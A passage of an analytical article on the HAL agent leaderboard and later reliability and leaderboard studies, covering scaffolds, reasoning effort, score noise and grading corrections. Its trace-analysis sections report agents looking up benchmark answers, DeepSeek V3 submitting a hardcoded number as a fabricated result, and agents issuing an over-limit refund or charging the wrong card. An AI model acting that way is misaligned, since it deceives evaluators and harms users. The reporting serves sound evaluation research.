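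Kapoor and colleagues also conclude that generalist scaffolds give up a lot of accuracy in exchange for working on many benchmarks. On CORE-Bench Hard, the task-specific CORE-Agent beat HAL's generalist scaffold with 9 of 12 model configurations. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, SWE-Agent beat it with 11 of 12, often by a wide margin. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 44% of the issues in SWE-Agent and 2% in the generalist scaffold. The exception was DeepSeek R1, whose SWE-Agent run solved nothing. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, but the missing cache discount inflates SWE-Agent's costs, so the generalist scaffold's real savings on SWE-bench Verified Mini were smaller.

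GAIA points the other way. The paper's appendix lists nine model configurations that the team ran there in both the generalist scaffold and Open Deep Research, the task-specific one. The generalist scaffold was more accurate with six of them. Its lead grew with later models, and it now holds the top three places on the Princeton University site. The site's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* page shows how much depends on the benchmark:

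| Benchmark | Generalist scaffold | Task-specific scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 74.6% for $178 | 30.9% for $452 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34.0% for $128 | 68.0% for $506 |

On GAIA, the generalist scaffold more than doubled the model's accuracy at less than half the cost. None of the 15 model configurations on the site's *HF Open Deep Research* page is on the frontier. These results suggest that Open Deep Research is a weak scaffold for these models, and perhaps that general tools suit GAIA's mix of searching, reading and calculation.

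On ScienceAgentBench, the generalist scaffold was less accurate and more expensive than the task-specific scaffold for all seven model configurations that were run in both. With o4-mini at low reasoning, for example, the generalist scaffold scored 19.6% at a cost of $77, while the task-specific one scored 27.4% for $4.

The SciCode results make it unclear whether a scaffold with tools is worth using. The main study used one that let the model run Python and search Wikipedia, but the team also tried simply asking the model for the solution. Across nine model configurations, the simple approach was more accurate with four, less accurate with three and equal with two, and it cost 12 to 66 times less. o4-mini without tools ($1.74) and o3 with tools ($111) tied for the highest accuracy, 9.2%. Each solved only six problems, so accuracy on SciCode doesn't distinguish the agents well. The difference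 in cost is much clearer, and it matches what the group found on HumanEval in 2024.

### Does more reasoning help?

In the abstract of the HAL paper, Kapoor and colleagues report "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but in the body they make the weaker claim that accuracy was equal or lower with higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons. Each comparison is between two reasoning settings for the same model, scaffold and benchmark. The settings were none and high for the Claude models, and low and high for o4-mini.

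The paper's detailed tables support only the weaker claim that higher reasoning effort did not reliably improve accuracy, which is still surprising. Higher effort lowered accuracy in 17 of 36 comparisons, left it unchanged in four and raised it in 15. Accuracy fell in less than half of the comparisons, and the split of 17 to 15 gives no reason to think that reasoning generally does harm.

The effect also varied by model and task. High reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy on TAU-bench Airline from 54% to 32% but raised o4-mini's on USACO from 31% to 58%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team tested later, it raised accuracy on CORE-Bench Hard from 38% to 44% in CORE-Agent but lowered it from 33% to 29% in the generalist scaffold, according to the site's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* page. For the Claude models in the main study, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning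 tokens, so the comparisons are weak evidence of what much longer reasoning would do.

More reasoning sometimes cost less. In SWE-Agent, all three models that the study ran at two reasoning levels were slightly cheaper at the higher level. A model that reasons longer before acting may need fewer steps and so resend its history fewer times.

### How much of a score is chance

Most of HAL's results come from a single run, because repeating the expensive benchmarks would have cost too much. The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which treats the tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. For an agent that solves half of 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 64%. With the 300 tasks of Online Mind2Web, the standard error at the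 same accuracy falls to about 3 points.

On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the agents ranked 4th to 12th all score between 46% and 54%, so their order means very little. Comparing two agents task by task would be somewhat more precise than comparing their totals, because both attempt the same issues, but a gap of two or three issues would still not be strong evidence that one is better. These agents' costs are easier to tell apart, ranging from $163 to $1,600.

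The few repeated runs confirm that chance affects the results. The Princeton University table for this benchmark includes two runs of SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.1. One solved 54% of the issues and the other 68%, and the costs differed almost twofold, at about $913 and $1,790. The site gives the average along with the lowest and highest values, and calls the range between them a confidence interval. That label is misleading because, with two independent runs, the range has only about a 50% chance of containing the agent's median score.

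Even the study's clearest gain from extra reasoning is less certain than it looks. In the paper, o4-mini scored 27 points higher on USACO with high reasoning than with low, a difference far too large to be chance over 307 problems by the formula above. But the site now lists 53.1% for low reasoning and 64.8% for high, a gain of about 12 points. The low-reasoning score rose by 22 points under the same model and scaffold names. That rise is also unlikely to be chance, so something in the setup probably changed between the runs, and a standard error doesn't account for such changes.

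## How the public leaderboard presents and corrects its results

The site has a page for each benchmark, with a table that lists one agent per row. The top row of the *CORE-Bench Hard* page, for example, shows the scaffold (Claude Code), the model (Claude Opus 4.5), a check mark for "verified", the accuracy (77.78%), the cost ($87.16), the number of runs (one) and a link to download the traces. The model column lists only the primary model, though some agents use a second one to interpret images or retrieve documents.

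Below the table, a chart plots accuracy against cost and shows the frontier. A heatmap shows how often each agent solved each task. It includes an "any agent" score, the share of tasks that at least one agent has solved, which indicates how close the benchmark is to saturation. This score tends to rise as the team adds agents, because one lucky success among the table's 49 rows is enough for a task to count.

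A bar chart shows how many output tokens each agent used. It leaves out input tokens, so it is a poor guide to cost. Another chart plots each model's best accuracy against its release date. The best result can come from any scaffold, so a jump on this chart may reflect a better scaffold rather than a better model. The token price settings at the bottom of the page change both the table and the charts.

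### Submissions and traces

Outside developers can also submit agents. They run the agent through the harness and give it a name, and further runs under the same name add to its run count. A "Verified" check mark means that the HAL team has reproduced the result. All 49 rows on the CORE-Bench Hard page have the mark, which adds little for the agents that the team ran itself. The mark also doesn't mean that a score is stable, since 47 of the rows list only one run. It is more useful for outside submissions, such as the Claude Code agents from the researcher Nicholas Carlini. Their rows also link to the agent's main code file, so readers can inspect the scaffold.

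Anyone can download the traces, but the team encrypts them first. On the home page, Princeton University explains that this is to stop automated scraping from contaminating the benchmarks. Model companies collect training data with programs that copy text from the web, and a model trained on the traces could learn the answers to the tasks. Researchers can decrypt the files in a minute with a script from the same page, which a scraper that copies everything it finds is unlikely to run. The encryption would not stop an agent that deliberately looked for the answers.

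Public traces let others recheck old results. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of SWE-bench, whose repository hosts the logs of submitted agents. After the discovery of a loophole involving the code's version history, people could use the logs to assess how much it had affected the leaderboard.

### Searching the traces with Docent

HAL has far too many traces for people to read them all, so Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to search 2,184 traces from four benchmarks. Docent is a tool from the research lab Transluce that uses a language model to find behavior the user describes. The main analysis leaves out TAU-bench and uses the remaining 1,634 traces, which come from 36 combinations of model and scaffold.

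The team wrote rules for identifying six kinds of agent behavior: breaking instructions, misusing tools, meeting an obstacle in the environment, recovering from an error, checking its work and cheating. On AssistantBench, for example, the rule for tool misuse flags an agent that fails at the same navigation step at least twice in a row without changing its approach. GPT-5 then applied the rules to every trace, including those of agents that used GPT-5.

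To check the flags, people read at least 30 flagged traces for each of three rules and calculated precision, the share of flags that were correct.

| Benchmark | Rule | Traces checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Breaking instructions | 49 | 0.87 |
| TAU-bench | Breaking instructions | 36 | 0.94 |
| CORE-Bench | Checking one's work | 31 | 1.00 |

The team did not measure how many cases Docent missed, which would have required reading long, unflagged traces in full. The checks also did not cover any of the rules for detecting cheating, so the accuracy of the cheating flags is unknown.

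On AssistantBench, Docent found eight cases in which an agent came across the answer to its task online. Kirgis (2025), a member of the HAL team, describes one such case in slides, in which a benchmark's dataset appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's search results and the agent opened the page and found the answer. In two of the three examples that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent carried on without using the answer. On CORE-Bench, some agents made up results when they could not reproduce a paper. For instance, DeepSeek V3 failed to render a document it needed and answered with a number it had written into the code.

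Docent also found harmful actions on TAU-bench. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the instructions allowed $100, and Claude Opus 4.1 paid with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the charge. All the published examples of these actions, including the $2,010 charge, come from a scaffold whose results the team had to discard.

That scaffold, TAU-bench Few Shot, came from the benchmark's official code repository. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with it when it discovered through the Docent analysis that the scaffold's prompts included tasks from the test. The harmful actions did occur, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often agents would take such actions when the prompts don't contain test tasks.

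On AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents met an obstacle in the setup, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in at least 40% of failed tasks. Some of these agents might have succeeded without the obstacle, while others would have failed anyway. To find out which, the team would have had to replay each attempt from the point of failure with the problem fixed, which it could not afford.

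### How CORE-Bench was solved

The biggest correction to HAL's results followed a test by Carlini, who was outside the team. In late November 2025, the team published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, using its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code and got 78% at about half the cost. The team spent three days checking this result. On December 3, according to Princeton University's *Insights* page, Kapoor announced that CORE-Bench was solved.

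Carlini had also found mistakes in the grading, which Kapoor (2025) explains in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. When the team built the benchmark, it ran each paper's code three times and used the results to calculate a range of acceptable answers. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and an agent whose answer differed only by a rounding error failed the task. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of the valid interpretations.

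Kapoor reports that the team regraded eight tasks as correct by hand and removed one that depended on a dataset no longer online. This raised the score from 78% to 95%, with two tasks still unsolved. These counts are slightly inconsistent, so the corrected score may be off by a task. The mistakes had been hard to notice when the best agents solved only about 20% of the benchmark, because few agents got far enough for them to matter.

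The table still ranks Opus 4.5 by its automatic score and gives the manual one in brackets. No other agent on the page has a manual score. It would therefore be unfair to compare the 95% with, say, the 51% that Claude Opus 4.1 got in CORE-Agent, since the strict grader may have rejected some of that agent's correct answers too. The automatic scores are the better basis for comparing scaffolds:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
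|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 is the best of the four models in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. Its score is nine points lower in Claude Code, but that is only four tasks out of 45 and could be chance. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, which is very unlikely to be chance. Kapoor was unsure of the reason. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones.

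This result undermines an assumption behind HAL's main study. The team had expected models and scaffolds to be largely independent, so that running every model in the same scaffold would be a fair comparison. If the models' ranking depends on the scaffold, this comparison shows only which model is best in that scaffold. Comparing each model in its best scaffold would require someone to find that scaffold for every model. Kapoor wrote that the team was considering using scaffolds suited to particular models and taking more suggestions from outsiders. He also called on AI companies to disclose the scaffolds behind their published scores.

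After the public tasks were solved, the team planned to open a second set of papers that it had reserved for when agents passed 80%. Reproducing papers in practice may still be harder than the benchmark, which includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and requires agents to reproduce only some of each paper's results.

### The pause and the move to reliability

The home page now lists 26,597 rollouts, about 4,900 more than the HAL paper reports. It also has an undated notice that the team has paused adding new models to focus on reliability. The newest models on the CORE-Bench Hard page date from November 2025, and the team's first reliability results appeared in February 2026, so the pause probably began that winter.

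The new results are on a separate dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the study behind it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They argue that accuracy does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or at random, or whether its failures do damage. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics in all, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

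| Dimension | What it covers | How the team tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have similar results, steps and costs | Runs each task five times |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Rewords instructions, changes data formats and makes tools fail at random |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Asks the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
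| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Has GPT-4o judge the traces |

The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It uses GAIA's 165 public questions and 26 of TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. It runs each benchmark with one scaffold.

The metric for consistent results is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that makes five attempts at a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, and (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 if four succeed. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes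 a catastrophe in the other 1%.

They conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the GAIA questions correctly and scored 0.79 for reliability, according to Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5* page. Another agent answered only 25.7% correctly but scored 0.82, according to Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* page. The weaker agent was more consistent, partly because it repeatedly failed the same questions. GPT-5.5 did better on the TAU-bench tasks, with 79.5% accuracy and a reliability of 0.89, second among the 15 agents, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page.

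Across both benchmarks, accuracy and reliability are more closely linked than the GAIA example suggests. The six most accurate agents on the dashboard are also the six most reliable. Average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and average reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, though the two scales are not directly comparable. Robustness is above 0.9 for 12 of the 15 agents, which leaves little room for the overall score to rise.

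Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan raise some objections to their own study in *New Paper*, a blog post about its first version. They acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also note that reliability may be improving quickly in absolute terms, since agents would reach 100% in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They doubt this will happen because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Very high accuracy could also make reliability less important, but they think high-stakes work without human review would need at least 99.9%.

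Four outside readers independently told the team that its consistency formula was wrong. The original version overestimated how much the results varied, so any task with mixed results scored zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 under the old formula and scores 0.36 under the new one. The blog post's range of 30% to 75% for this metric predates the correction. The dashboard's current averages range from 0.55 to 0.87, though they also reflect newer models and other fixes.

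The team also found that agents in HAL's generalist scaffold could access GAIA's answers. The harness scored answers outside the agent's environment, but each task's input file contained the correct answer and was in a folder the agent could access. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites with copies of the answers. For the final version of the reliability study, the team removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked common sites that host GAIA. It also fixed a missing software component that had made the agent fail every task with an Excel file.

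These discoveries cast doubt on the generalist scaffold's lead over Open Deep Research in HAL's main GAIA ranking. If the same loopholes existed during those runs, they could explain part of the lead. The Excel problem would have lowered the generalist scaffold's scores, so the net effect is unclear.

### The Open Agent Leaderboard

A newer project starts from the view that Kapoor reached after the CORE-Bench result, that the scaffold matters too much to treat as a fixed background. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* (2026) ranks whole agent systems, each a particular scaffold with a particular model, by their average success and cost per task on six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover coding, customer service, technical support, personal assistance and research. At launch, the top five were:

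| Scaffold | Model | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 |

Opus 4.5 did slightly better in a scaffold built with OpenAI's software than in Claude Code, so a company's own scaffold is not always the best one for its models. The developers still found that the choice of model explained most of the differences in success. They also found that failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones. Readers could not see this difference on a leaderboard that reports only total cost.

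Like HAL, the live *Open Agent Leaderboard* page plots a frontier of accuracy against spending. HAL ranks agents separately on each benchmark, while the newer leaderboard combines its six benchmarks into one ranking and also shows the separate scores. The combined ranking makes it easier to choose an agent for varied work, but it depends on which six benchmarks the developers picked.

The two projects also reached different conclusions about general-purpose scaffolds. In HAL's results, these usually scored lower than task-specific scaffolds on benchmarks other than GAIA, whereas the Open Agent Leaderboard's developers report that general agents matched or beat the best specialized systems on most of their benchmarks. Their comparison is less controlled than HAL's because they took the specialized scores from each benchmark's original leaderboard, where the agents may use different models.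 Some of the general agents' success could therefore come from better models.
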